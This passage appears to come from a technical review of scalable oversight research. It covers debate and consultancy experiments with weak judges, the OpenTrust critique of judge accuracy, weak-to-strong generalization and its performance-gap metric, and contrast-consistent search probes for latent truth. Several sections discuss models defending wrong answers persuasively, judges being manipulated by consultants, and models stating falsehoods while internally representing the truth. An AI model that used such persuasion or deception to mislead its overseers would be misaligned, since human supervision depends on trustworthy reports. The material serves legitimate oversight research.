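A judge who believes 90% of the consultants arguing for the right answer and 60% of those arguing for the wrong one scores 65% if half of the consultants are right, and 82% if 84% are right. Random assignment makes only half of them right, although a capable model would usually pick the right answer if it could choose. It also makes models argue for answers they don't believe, and training for honesty may make them bad at that.

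In 2024, Fabien Roger proposed open consultancy, in which the model chooses the side it defends. He thought an untrained consultant would be a weak baseline, so he also wanted researchers to train the model, using the probability that the judge assigned to its answer as the reward. For their version, Kenton and colleagues selected existing consultancies in which the assigned answer happened to match the one the model would have given by itself. They didn't train the model or collect new arguments.

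The consultant's own choice was right on 88% of the questions with an article, 84% of the text questions without one, and 71% of the questions with images. Judges were about equally convinced by its right and wrong choices. In open debate, one debater picks an answer and its opponent has to take the other one. Judges rejected wrong choices far more often in open debate than with consultancy, but they also rejected more of the right ones. Overall, they were more accurate with open consultancy on the questions with an article. On the other questions, the strongest judge did about equally well with both methods, and weaker judges did better with consultancy.

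In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested open consultancy on 192 people. Each participant answered four two-option questions and could ask a language model about them. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language. Participants knew that the model was usually but not always right. The researchers had chosen the questions so that its answer was right on exactly three of the four. Participants answered 71% correctly, less than the 75% they would have scored by copying the model.

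Half of the participants had first read the model's arguments for both answers. They moved less towards the model's answer than the others did, and their final accuracy was 73%, compared with 69%. The planned test showed no significant benefit overall, but in an exploratory test these participants were more accurate on the questions where the model was wrong. Kenton and colleagues saw a similar pattern with open debate.

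### Measuring the reward for honesty

Judge accuracy may be the wrong thing to measure, since a judge can score well by simply trusting the model. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue this in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* using a protocol they call OpenTrust, in which the model picks an answer and the judge always believes it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the right answer to more than 90% of a sample of school maths problems, so OpenTrust would beat most serious methods even though it involves no supervision. They add that if debate beats randomly assigned consultancy, this shows only that hearing both sides is better than hearing only the wrong side half of the time.

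They propose to measure how much an agent gains by defending the truth. Let p₁ be the probability that the judge gives to the right answer after an agent has argued for it. Let p₂ be the probability that it gives to the wrong answer after an agent has argued for that one instead. The agent score difference is

log p₁ − log p₂.

The two probabilities come from different conversations and needn't add up to 1. With p₁ = 0.8 and p₂ = 0.6, the difference between their natural logs is about 0.29. Under OpenTrust both probabilities are 1, so the difference is 0 and the agent gains nothing from honesty.

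In their experiments, the researchers used squared errors instead of logarithms to avoid infinite scores. That version simplifies to 2(p₁ − p₂), twice the gap between the judge's trust in an honest agent and its trust in a lying one. Like Youden's J for yes/no verdicts, it doesn't depend on how often agents choose to be honest.

They tried it on 100 maths problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge and stronger models as agents, some of which had a calculator. Halving the reported scores gives the gaps in trust, in percentage points:

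| Protocol | Gap in trust between an honest and a lying agent |
|---|---|
| Debate, four variants | 68 to 71 |
| Judge alone | 62 |
| One argument, no questions | 61 |
| Consultancy, four variants | 14 to 18 |

Debate did best, but its lead over an unaided judge was modest and rests on one judge model and 100 easy problems. The consultancy result is striking, and the researchers think that allowing questions made the judge easier to manipulate. But the consultants also worked from a different prompt, so the questions may not fully explain the result.

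The researchers acknowledge a weakness in the measure, which assumes that a model told to defend a wrong answer does so about as well as a genuinely deceptive model would. The measure also requires someone to know which answer is right.

### Judges who start with an opinion

A judge may be right after a debate because it already knew the answer. Comparisons with an unaided judge allow for this on average, but Carro, Mester and colleagues recorded each judge's answer before and after the debate in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, on ten little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair.

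About half of the judges held a correct general belief about the topic, and half held a false one. For instance, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed is more likely to accept that American policy in the 1970s concerned only exploratory research.

People's accuracy rose significantly after a debate, from 41.3% to 57.6%. After a consultancy with an assigned answer, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate percentages match 38 and then 53 correct answers from 92 people. The final score is not clearly better than chance, since 92 people guessing would get at least 53 right about once in eleven tries. A debate that only made people drop their opinions and guess would have raised accuracy from 41% to about 50%.

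Another group gives better evidence that people learned something. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after they read a debate, and discussing it with each other afterwards added nothing. The gain was not significant after correction for multiple tests, but a group of that size would be unlikely to reach 63% by guessing. The best result for people came from pooling answers without discussion and weighting each vote by the voter's confidence, which raised group accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

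Results were less consistent for the model judges. Without any added beliefs, the commercial models already answered most questions correctly. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which could be noise. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, roughly chance level.

The researchers then wrote a true or a false general belief into each model's instructions. After the debates, the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4 judges rose from 91.4% to 93.4% if they had a true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% if they had a false one, so the same debates seem to have reinforced what each group already believed. But Gemini 2.5 Pro judges with a false belief improved from 3.5% to 20.2%, so the paper's title somewhat overstates its results.

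A model that sticks to a belief given in its prompt may be following instructions, while the people in the study held their own beliefs. This makes the direct comparison between people and models less reliable than the before-and-after figures for either.

### Models that disagree by themselves

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, had models defend their own answers instead of assigned ones. Two strong models independently answered hard multiple-choice questions, and the researchers kept only the 620 questions that exactly one of them answered correctly. The judge could therefore still count on one model defending the right answer.

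One study compared debate with a method in which the two models look together for the point their disagreement depends on and may change their positions. Averaged over twelve combinations of question set, judge and pair of models, the weak judges were right 19.6% of the time without help, 49.2% after debate and 62.1% after this joint search. They were right 57.0% of the time after reading two explanations written separately, so the exchange between debating models apparently lowered the judges' accuracy.

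But a judge that always sided with the stronger of the two models would have scored 64.6%. The joint search beat that strategy for GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking (67.6% against 64.9%) but did worse for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 (56.5% against 64.4%). The models agreed in the end at least 96% of the time, and the judge almost always accepted their shared answer. The experiment therefore mainly tests whether two strong models can correct each other. It also left out questions on which both models started with a wrong answer. Anyone supervising open-ended work would run into such cases and could easily miss them.

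### A critic in place of the second answer

Elasky and colleagues removed the second answer. A proposer writes a solution to a programming problem or a logic puzzle. A critic, which is a second copy of the same model, reads the solution and decides whether to agree. Both then argue for their own views, and neither may switch sides. The weaker judge decides whether the solution is right. The baseline is open consultancy, which leaves out the critic.

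Because the critic is free to agree, an objection is itself evidence against the answer, provided the critic is competent. In open debate with two options, one side has to object every time, so the judge learns nothing from the fact of an objection.

The table shows how much debate changed macro-F1 compared with consultancy, and how often the judge had checked the solution instead of summarising the speakers' claims when its verdict was correct.

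| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 (points) | Own checking: consultancy | Own checking: debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

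The changes in the last two rows are indistinguishable from zero. Part of the gain for the larger Qwen pair came from the wording of the judge's prompt. The original prompt instructed the judge to be sceptical, which made it reject many correct solutions after consultancy. With a simpler prompt, the consultancy score rose and the gain from debate shrank to 7.3 points, which is still significant.

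In the three pairings where debate helped, it lowered the share of wrong solutions the judge accepted by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while the share of right solutions the judge rejected stayed about the same. That is useful for training, where accepting a wrong solution rewards the model for bad work. On the programming problems, a second consultant did not close the gap to debate, so the benefit doesn't come only from giving the judge more text. When the judge saw only the solution and the critic's opening statement, it gave the same verdict as after the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases.

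An example in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, shows how a good objection can help a judge. The task was to build a tree of n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s, or to report that this is impossible. The proposer's program reported that a case was impossible only when s was below n, but the smallest possible sum is 2n − 1, which occurs when every node except the root is a child of the root. Without a critic, the judge worked through the sample inputs, made a table of checks and accepted the program. When a critic pointed out that n = 3 and s = 3 is impossible because the minimum is 5, the judge confirmed the bound, traced the program on that input and rejected the program.

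In a debate between the gpt-oss models, the critic correctly objected that the program failed when n = 0. The judge drew up a table here too, and in the row for n = 0 it cited a special case that the program did not contain. It then dismissed the objection with high confidence.

From such cases and the scores, Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps only if the critic is better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees only the solution. The judge must also treat the critic's objections as claims to check. All five debaters were better at verifying solutions than at producing them, but this wasn't enough, because debate still failed on two pairings. In both, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked solutions less often once a critic had spoken.

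Both parts of the condition failed together, so the five pairings can't show whether the failure of one part alone would spoil a debate. The three successful pairings were also the most capable, so general ability may explain part of the difference. For these reasons, Elasky and colleagues call the condition a hypothesis.

The criticism of judge accuracy also applies here. On the successful pairings, the judge's macro-F1 after a debate was within 3 points of the critic's own, so a judge that copied the critic's verdict would have scored about the same. According to the transcripts, these judges did check the critic's verdicts. But nobody told a critic to mislead them, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have caught a critic that tried to get a bad solution accepted.

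The tasks also needed machine-checkable answers so that the researchers could score the judge. Programs have test inputs and each logic puzzle has a single correct grid, so a critic can point to a specific error in either. Pilot debates on maths problems went badly, even though a machine could check the final answers, because the models often reached the right number by nonsensical steps. A sound objection to the reasoning therefore didn't show that the answer was wrong. The same problem occurred on olympiad problems from the previous few months, which the models were unlikely to have memorised. Elasky and colleagues want to try maths graded by rubric next, because each criterion would provide a specific claim for the critic to attack and the judge to check. They have not yet tested debate on research proposals or experimental plans, the kind of work they ultimately want it to supervise.

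## Weak supervisors that give binary labels

Developers can use a weak judge's verdicts as training labels for a stronger model, much as companies train chatbots on human ratings. The strong model may learn the task the judge was attempting and do it better than the judge, instead of copying the judge's mistakes. Researchers call this weak-to-strong generalization.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced the standard experiment at OpenAI. (Collin Burns also led the work on contrast-consistent search.) The researchers give a small language model the role of the human supervisor:

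1. They train the small model on true labels for half of a dataset. It then labels the other half, with mistakes. Its own test accuracy is the weak performance.
2. They train a large model on these flawed labels. Its test accuracy is the weak-to-strong performance.
3. They train another copy of the large model on true labels. Its test accuracy, the strong ceiling, stands for the best the large model can do on the task.

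The performance gap recovered (PGR) says how far the second model gets from the first towards the third:

PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak).

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%, the PGR is 15/30, or 50%. The PGR is 0 if the student only matches its supervisor and negative if it does worse.

A positive PGR is possible because the student doesn't learn the task from the labels alone. It was already trained on a huge amount of text, and it probably represents some distinction between good and bad answers internally. The labels then only have to indicate which distinction the trainers want.

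### Labels, moves and preferences

Burns and colleagues ran the experiment on 22 language datasets, on chess puzzles and on human preferences between chatbot replies. They converted every language dataset to binary classification. For example, a question about which planet has the shortest day, with the options Jupiter, Saturn, Earth and Mars, becomes two items, "Jupiter" with the label 1 and "Saturn" with the label 0. The other two wrong answers are dropped to keep the numbers of right and wrong answers equal. Where one label still made up more than 55% of a dataset, the researchers discarded items at random until the two labels were equal, so guessing scores about 50% on all 22 datasets.

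The supervisor judges one answer at a time, so it can approve both Jupiter and Saturn as answers to the same question. Its label is a probability, such as 0.7, rather than just a yes or no.

In chess, the supervisor has to write the best move, and the student learns from 50,000 of the supervisor's moves. In the preference task, the supervisor scores two replies to the same user separately, and the difference between the scores gives the probability that the second is better. The true label is a human labeller's choice.

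| Task | What the supervisor supplies | PGR with plain training |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets | whether one answer is right | above 20% even for very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | a move | near 0 for the smallest supervisors, up to more than 40% when the two models are close in size |
| Chatbot preferences | which of two replies is better | about 10%, almost never above 20% |

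The binary format alone can't explain this ranking, because the preference task also has two labels and a chance level of 50%, yet has the worst results. Burns and colleagues leave the reason open, but PGR rose by about 10 to 20 percentage points when they first trained the student to predict the text of the replies, without any preferences. This suggests that the student hadn't clearly represented the quality the labels were about.

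A student can also outperform its weak supervisor when the labels are not binary. In a smaller experiment, AlexNet, an old image classifier, labelled pictures from ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories. AlexNet was right 56.6% of the time, the student trained on its labels 64.2%, and the ceiling model 74.9%, so the student recovered 41.5% of the performance gap (PGR).

In chess, PGR can also be positive when training made the model worse. Some students that learned from much weaker supervisors solved fewer puzzles than the same model with no extra training. That model is a demanding baseline because it had seen many chess games during pre-training, but the PGR formula leaves it out.

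### Errors that average out and errors that don't

With two labels, a supervisor can be wrong about an item only by giving it the opposite label. If these errors are random, the student can average them out. Suppose the supervisor is right 70% of the time, and the student groups 21 similar right answers together. Each answer has a 70% chance of being labeled "correct", and there is a 97% chance that most of the 21 are. The student cannot predict which labels are wrong, so the true rule fits the labels better than any other, even though it agrees with only 70% of them.

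Suppose a weak supervisor labels every astronomy answer backwards and every other answer correctly. If astronomy makes up 30% of the items, the supervisor's accuracy is 70%. But a student trained on these labels can match all of them by reversing its verdicts on astronomy, and more data will only make it more certain of those reversed verdicts.

The table compares these two supervisors with two others that are also 70% accurate on a balanced dataset. It assumes an ideal student that could get everything right with true labels, sees unlimited weak labels, and gives each kind of item the supervisor's more common verdict.

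| Supervisor's errors | Student's accuracy | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| 30% of labels flipped at random | 100% | 100% |
| Always wrong on one 30% of the items | 70% | 0% |
| Right 10% of the time on one quarter of the items and 90% elsewhere | 75% | 17% |
| Accepts all right answers and a random 60% of wrong ones | 50% | −67% |

In the third row, the student removes the scattered errors and keeps the systematic ones. In the last row, the errors are random but all go in one direction, so most wrong answers are labeled "correct" and the student learns to approve everything. This case is plausible because model judges often accept too many wrong answers.

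The lenient supervisor's labels still contain the information the student needs. A student that reports probabilities will give right answers a probability of 1 and wrong ones 0.6, so a cutoff of 0.8 separates them perfectly. To find that cutoff, the experimenter has to know that half of the answers are right. Estimating the share from the supervisor's labels would give 80%, and the resulting cutoff would let through many wrong answers.

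### Testing the two kinds of error

Burns and colleagues tried artificial supervisors on SciQ, a set of science questions. They trained probes on the activations of a medium-sized model. The supervisors could use only some of the numbers in the activations, while the student could use all of them and so could reproduce anything a supervisor did. The student hardly improved on its supervisor. When the researchers instead flipped true labels at random until they were as inaccurate as the supervisor's, the student did much better than its labels. They also added random flips to the labels of a supervisor that used the first 300 numbers, and the student recovered roughly that supervisor's accuracy before the flips, as in the third row of the table.

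Real weak models fall between these extremes, as shown by how often the student agrees with its supervisor on new items. If the supervisor is 70% accurate and the student is always right, they agree on 70% of the items. If the student makes mistakes unrelated to the supervisor's, they agree less often, so agreement above 70% means the student shares some of the supervisor's errors. Burns and colleagues found agreement above the supervisor's accuracy in many cases, but larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, although their training rewarded copying.

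To let the student disagree, the researchers added a confidence loss. The student no longer learns to match the weak label w alone, but a mixture of w and its own current verdict v:

target = (1 − α)w + αv,

where v is 1 if the student's probability exceeds a cutoff and 0 otherwise. For the largest students α rises to 0.75 during training. If the weak label is 0.3 but the student thinks the answer is right, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or about 0.83. The program sets the cutoff so that exactly half of each batch counts as correct, which is also what the lenient supervisor's student would need. This balancing made little difference on most datasets but a large one on a few.

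With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language datasets from about 25% to nearly 80%, but it slightly hurt smaller students. It depends on the student having trouble predicting the supervisor's mistakes. When the researchers put the supervisor's verdict into the question ("I think this is incorrect. What do you think?"), average PGR fell to 0.2% with plain training and 4.6% with the confidence loss. They worry that future models will find human errors easy to predict because they will have learned from so much human text.

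Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, derive a limit of this kind for a simplified model. Let d be the distance between the student's parameters and those that would reproduce the truth. Training on weak labels is sure to move the student towards the truth, on average, as long as

μd² − φd > 0, that is, d > φ/μ.

Here μ measures how strongly true labels would pull the student back towards the truth, and φ is the most that the supervisor's systematic bias can distort that pull. So the student improves at first and then stalls at a distance from the truth that depends on the bias. The result only holds if the student starts close enough to the truth, which pre-training is meant to ensure. In hundreds of versions of the Pythia and OLMo language models saved during pre-training, the effect was absent early on and appeared later.

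Systematic errors also matter more when supervisors label unfamiliar material. In Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, the supervisor learned from ordinary ImageNet pictures and then labelled corrupted ones. The student did worse than its supervisor on 11 of the 19 types of corruption. Their remedy uses several weak models. The student first learns from the items on which they all agree, then learns how much weight to give each model. The best weak model usually got the highest weight, even though the student had no true labels. As with averaging judges, this does not remove errors that all the weak models share.

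### Supervisors that write or grade

A supervisor that writes a demonstration can go wrong in far more ways than one that gives a yes/no verdict, but this can be an advantage when its errors are spread over many answers. For example, a chess supervisor that finds the best move in only 30% of similar positions, and otherwise picks at random among 20 others, still names the best move more often than any other. If a supervisor choosing between two labels is right only 30% of the time, the wrong label gets the majority. The student can in effect count votes in chess because the moves come from a fixed list, so the same move can recur.

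Written explanations can't be counted as votes the way binary labels can. Suppose a weak supervisor writes a thousand explanations of why Jupiter's day is shorter than Earth's, and all of them mention a spinning skater but leave out what slowed Jupiter down. A student that learns to reproduce them will learn the omission along with the wording and level of detail, because no label marks the omission as a mistake. A yes/no label gives the student much less information, but it lets the student use its own knowledge of what makes an answer right.

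Grades on a scale have a similar problem. Some model judges overrated weak but polished proofs. A student could easily learn this error because polish is visible in the text, and training on these grades would teach the student to write polished proofs, whether or not they were valid.

The confidence loss is also hard to apply to text generation. Burns and colleagues say its balancing step is practical only with few classes, since nobody can set a cutoff so that half of all possible essays count as correct. Jeon and colleagues left the loss out of their text-generation experiments because it didn't fit the models' outputs.

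### Newer binary experiments and the instability of PGR

Many later studies kept the conversion. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026) used binary versions of SciQ, BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage) and CosmosQA (common-sense questions about a passage). The student model, Qwen-14B, first learns to predict whether it knows the answer to a question. It then trains on its own answer if it probably knows, and otherwise on the weak label, which the researchers adjust towards the labels of similar questions.

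The results on BoolQ show how PGR behaves with two different supervisors:

| Model or training method | Accuracy, GPT-2 as supervisor | PGR | Accuracy, Qwen-1.8B as supervisor | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor alone | 64.9% | 0% | 78.9% | 0% |
| Plain training | 65.9% | 3.9% | 80.9% | 17.6% |
| Confidence loss | 62.2% | −10.8% | 82.5% | 32.9% |
| Selective method | 68.6% | 14.9% | 83.4% | 40.7% |
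| Ceiling | 89.9% | 100% | 89.9% | 100% |

With GPT-2 as supervisor, PGR ranges from −10.8% to 14.9% depending on the method. The gap between supervisor and ceiling is 25 percentage points of accuracy, so each point of accuracy equals 4 points of PGR. The best and worst methods therefore differ by only 6.4 points of accuracy, and even the best student is more than 20 points below the ceiling.

With the better supervisor, the gap shrinks to 11 points, so each point of accuracy is worth about 9 points of PGR. On SciQ the gap is only 9.6 points. The selective method scored 90.6% there and the next-best method 89.6%, giving PGRs of 71% and 60%. On a 1,000-item test, an accuracy near 90% has a standard deviation of almost 1 point from sampling alone, which can move PGR by about 10 points. If the gap were 2 points, the same noise would move PGR by almost 50 points.

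The denominator of the PGR is the ceiling model's score minus the supervisor's, and both scores are estimates. On a dataset where the larger model does worse than the smaller one even with true labels, the denominator can be negative, and a student that beats its supervisor then gets a negative PGR. Reporting the three accuracies beside the PGR is safer. Burns and colleagues take the median over their 22 datasets, which keeps one extreme value from dominating the result.

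Unlike plain training, the selective method also uses true answers from another question set, ARC, to teach the student to predict what it knows. A control that trained on ARC in the same way, but left the weak labels unchanged, achieved about two thirds of the method's gain over plain training on BoolQ, three quarters on SciQ and a third on CosmosQA. So part of the benefit probably comes from the extra training on true answers rather than from choosing between labels.

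### Generated text and interactive tasks

Jeon and colleagues also studied students that write text. A weak model learned from human judgements of which replies were more helpful, then labelled pairs of replies by which was less harmful. The student trained to write replies like the preferred ones, and GPT-4o judged the results in comparisons. Their method of combining supervisors did 33% better than the best alternative. The student's output is open-ended, but the supervisor still gives a binary label for which of two replies is better. Since GPT-4o's preferences serve as the ground truth, a student could score higher by writing in a style that GPT-4o likes.

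*Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does not use verdicts. Its models act in a simulated online shop (WebShop), science laboratory (ScienceWorld) and household (AlfWorld). A shopping task might ask for a concealer in the shade nutmeg, suitable for sensitive skin, for under 40 dollars. The environment scores each attempt, with partial credit in the shop and the laboratory. One model got 0.5 for buying a product that met only some of the requirements.

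The weak model, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, first learns from expert demonstrations and then attempts each task several times. The researchers merge the attempts into a tree, where attempts that begin with the same actions share a branch. In one method, the strong model, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, learns to prefer the better continuation wherever a good attempt and a bad one diverge. In the other, a search algorithm picks the most promising path through the tree, and the strong model learns to imitate it. The table gives average scores out of 100.

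| Model | WebShop | ScienceWorld | AlfWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model, expert demonstrations | 47.1 | 41.2 | 44.8 |
| Strong model, expert demonstrations | 51.0 | 53.6 | 51.5 |
| Strong model, pairs from the weak model's attempts | 53.2 | 55.4 | 56.0 |
| Strong model, best paths from the weak model's attempts | 56.9 | 58.2 | 57.5 |
| Ceiling model | 58.3 | 56.9 | 59.0 |

The effect is large by these scores. The best-path method has a PGR of 88% in the shop, 108% in the laboratory and 89% in the household. A PGR above 100% means that the method outperformed the ceiling model, which learned to prefer expert attempts to its own. The structure of the tree also helps. In AlfWorld, with Llama 3 8B as the strong model, random pairs of good and bad attempts raised the score from 59.7 to 60.4, and pairs from the tree raised it to 61.9.

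These percentages aren't comparable with those of Burns and colleagues, because the supervision isn't weak in the same sense. The weak model produces the attempts, but the environment scores them, using the same kind of score that the researchers later use to test the student. Failed attempts are therefore marked as failures in the training data. In Burns and colleagues' experiment, nobody corrects the supervisor's mistakes before the student learns from them. The same would be true of a weak supervisor of research reports or long proofs, since no environment scores that kind of work.

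Ye and colleagues describe weak-to-strong generalization on complex tasks such as reasoning as largely unexplored. Chess is the original paper's closest test of such tasks, because the supervisor produces its own answer and no environment corrects it. Although chess moves are short and a program can check them against the known best move, students trained by the smallest supervisors gained almost nothing.

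## Truth probes built on pairs of opposite statements

A student trained on weak labels may learn the supervisor's systematic mistakes along with the task. In 2022, a year before the weak-to-strong experiments, Burns and colleagues proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method that needs no labels. A language model may write something false because its training rewarded it for imitating or pleasing people, yet still represent the truth internally. A probe, a small classifier on the model's activations, might be able to detect that truth. Training a probe usually requires labelled examples, but CCS instead uses the fact that one of the two answers to a yes-or-no question is right and the other is wrong.

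### CCS step by step

The method starts from a set of yes-or-no questions without their answers and a model whose weights stay fixed.

1. A program writes each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". "Is Jupiter the planet with the shortest day? Yes" and the same question followed by "No" form a contrast pair.
2. The model processes both texts, and the program saves the activations at the last token, φ₊ for "Yes" and φ₋ for "No". In GPT-J, one of the models in the study, each is a list of 4,096 numbers.
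3. The program subtracts the average of all the φ₊ from each φ₊, and the average of all the φ₋ from each φ₋.
4. A linear probe turns each adjusted activation into a number between 0 and 1, p = σ(θ·φ + b). Here θ is a list of weights, b is a constant, and the sigmoid function σ squeezes any number into that range.
5. Training adjusts θ and b to minimise this loss, averaged over all pairs:

L = [p₊ − (1 − p₋)]² + min(p₊, p₋)²

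6. The probe's answer to a question depends on whether the following average is above or below 0.5:

p̃ = ½[p₊ + (1 − p₋)]

The two texts in a pair differ in their last word and in whether they are true. Step 3 removes the effect of the last word. Without this step, a probe could reach a loss of zero by outputting 1 for every text that ends in "Yes" and 0 for every text that ends in "No".

The consistency loss is zero when the probabilities of a statement and its opposite add up to 1. The confidence loss pushes the lower of the two towards 0. Suppose the probe outputs 0.9 for "Yes" and 0.2 for "No". The consistency loss is (0.9 − (1 − 0.2))² = 0.01, the confidence loss is 0.2² = 0.04, and the prediction is ½(0.9 + (1 − 0.2)) = 0.85. If both outputs are 0.5, the consistency loss is 0 but the confidence loss is 0.25. Both losses are needed because a useless probe could minimize the consistency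 loss alone by always outputting 0.5, or the confidence loss alone by always outputting 0.

The loss doesn't determine which side of 0.5 means "Yes", so Burns and colleagues scored each probe by the better of its two labellings.

### Results on ten binary datasets

Most of the ten datasets did not consist of yes-or-no questions, so the researchers converted them into questions with two possible answers. AG News, for example, sorts news stories into four topics. For each story, they kept the correct topic and a random wrong one, and one statement in the contrast pair ended in "choice 1" and the other in "choice 2". For film and product reviews, the endings were "positive" and "negative". After balancing, guessing scores 50% on every dataset.

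The table compares CCS with asking the model directly, after shifting the model's threshold so that its answers split evenly between the two options. The supervised probe learned from the true labels. The average leaves out a sixth model, T0, which had been trained on nine of the ten datasets.

| Model | Asking the model | CCS | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3% | 62.1% | 79.8% |
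| DeBERTa | 76.3% | 78.5% | 86.1% |
| GPT-J | 56.0% | 61.7% | 78.1% |
| T5 | 58.8% | 71.5% | 84.6% |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4% | 82.1% | 89.8% |
| Average | 67.2% | 71.2% | 83.7% |

Nearly two thirds of the 4-point average gain over asking the models directly comes from T5, and without T5 the average gain is under 2 points. All of these models date from 2022 or earlier, so the percentages are now mainly of historical interest. The supervised probe reached 83.7%, so the activations contained a good deal of information that CCS did not find.

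Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by putting absurd answers before each question, such as that telescopes work by emitting eye beams. The accuracy of UnifiedQA's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. In this case, the model's activations seem to have been more reliable than its answers. But the other models mostly resisted the prefix, and correct answers in the same place had a similar effect, so the prefix may have confused UnifiedQA without teaching it to give false answers.

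### How much the pairs contribute

An experiment in the original paper separates the two ideas in CCS, the contrast pairs and the loss. The researchers computed the difference φ₊ − φ₋ for every question, found the direction along which these differences vary most (the top principal component), and sorted the questions by whether they fell above or below zero along it. This method uses no probabilities and no consistency loss, yet it scored 70.1% on average. A second method, which looked for a direction that splits the differences into two well-separated clusters, scored 70.2%. Both achieved about 95% of CCS's margin over the 50% expected from guessing.

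Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, repeated the comparison on five datasets and added probes with random weights and no training:

| Activations | CCS | Top principal component | Untrained probes | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedQA, encoder | 69% | 74% | 64% | 88% |
| UnifiedQA, decoder | 83% | 75% | 63% | 91% |
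| DeBERTa | 77% | 86% | 73% | 91% |
| GPT-Neo | 55% | 57% | 56% | 76% |
| Average | 71% | 73% | 64% | 87% |

CCS closes about 57% of the gap between 50% accuracy and the supervised probe's accuracy, but only about 31% of the gap between the untrained probes and the supervised probe. On GPT-Neo, it did no better than an untrained probe. Fry and colleagues conclude that the paired data explain the method's success and that the exact loss is not essential.

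Untrained probes do so well partly because better-of-two scoring flips the answers of any probe that gets most questions wrong. In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, untrained probes averaged 75% accuracy on some easy datasets. Burns replied that going from 75% to 95% still cuts errors to a fifth, and doubted that random probes do this well on most models and datasets. Fry and colleagues' results fit both views, since their untrained probes scored well above 50% but varied a lot between models.

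### A probe that compares

The averaging in step 6 has a consequence that the probabilities hide. The prediction p̃ is above 0.5 exactly when p₊ is greater than p₋. Because the sigmoid function always increases and b is the same for both texts, this happens exactly when

θ·(φ₊ − φ₋) > 0.

As Fry and colleagues point out, CCS therefore classifies a question only by comparing its two statements. If the probe outputs 0.95 for "Yes" and 0.90 for "No", CCS answers "Yes", even though the probe rates both statements as very likely. In an example from the BoolQ reading questions, the probe's 0.5 cutoff did not cleanly separate the true statements from the false ones.

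This makes CCS a forced choice between two options. An accuracy of 80% means the probe picks the true statement in 80% of the pairs. Its accuracy on statements shown one at a time could be different.

The probes' outputs also don't reliably indicate confidence. On BoolQ, the probe on UnifiedQA's encoder gave much more extreme outputs than the probe on its decoder, but it was right only 52% of the time, compared with 98% for the decoder probe. BoolQ was part of UnifiedQA's training, which probably helps explain the 98%. So the 0.85 in the worked example doesn't mean that the answer has an 85% chance of being right, and Fry and colleagues suggest not describing the outputs as probabilities.

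According to *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, trained CCS probes sometimes had a higher loss on test questions than a probe that ignores its input and always outputs 0.4, which has a loss of 0.4² + (0.4 + 0.4 − 1)² = 0.20. The trained probes often rated both statements in a pair as true, or both as false. Their accuracy was still high because the true statement usually got the higher score.

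The same work tested whether the direction CCS finds is unique. After training one probe, the researcher trained another that had to be orthogonal to it, so that it could not use the same combination of activations, and repeated this 20 times. For UnifiedQA, average accuracy fell only from 92% to 91% at the second probe and declined slowly after that. This leaves at least 20 candidates for the direction that represents what the model takes to be true. Burns objected that the 20 probes may be versions of one classifier that all sort the questions the same way, since many different planes can separate two distant clusters in a space with thousands of dimensions. Deciding between these readings would require cases where the probes disagree, and the datasets contain few of them if every probe is right about 90% of the time.

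### Consistency as an eigenvalue problem

Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, tested what each part of the loss contributes. They trained probes on the activations of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, using either the full loss or only one of its two parts. The table shows the average accuracy over 30 random starting points on the five datasets where CCS works well.

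| Dataset | Full loss | Confidence only | Consistency only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 100% | 100% | 66% |
| Spanish–English translations | 99% | 96% | 64% |
| Cities and their countries | 99% | 98% | 70% |
| Amazon reviews | 93% | 94% | 67% |
| IMDb film reviews | 87% | 81% | 60% |

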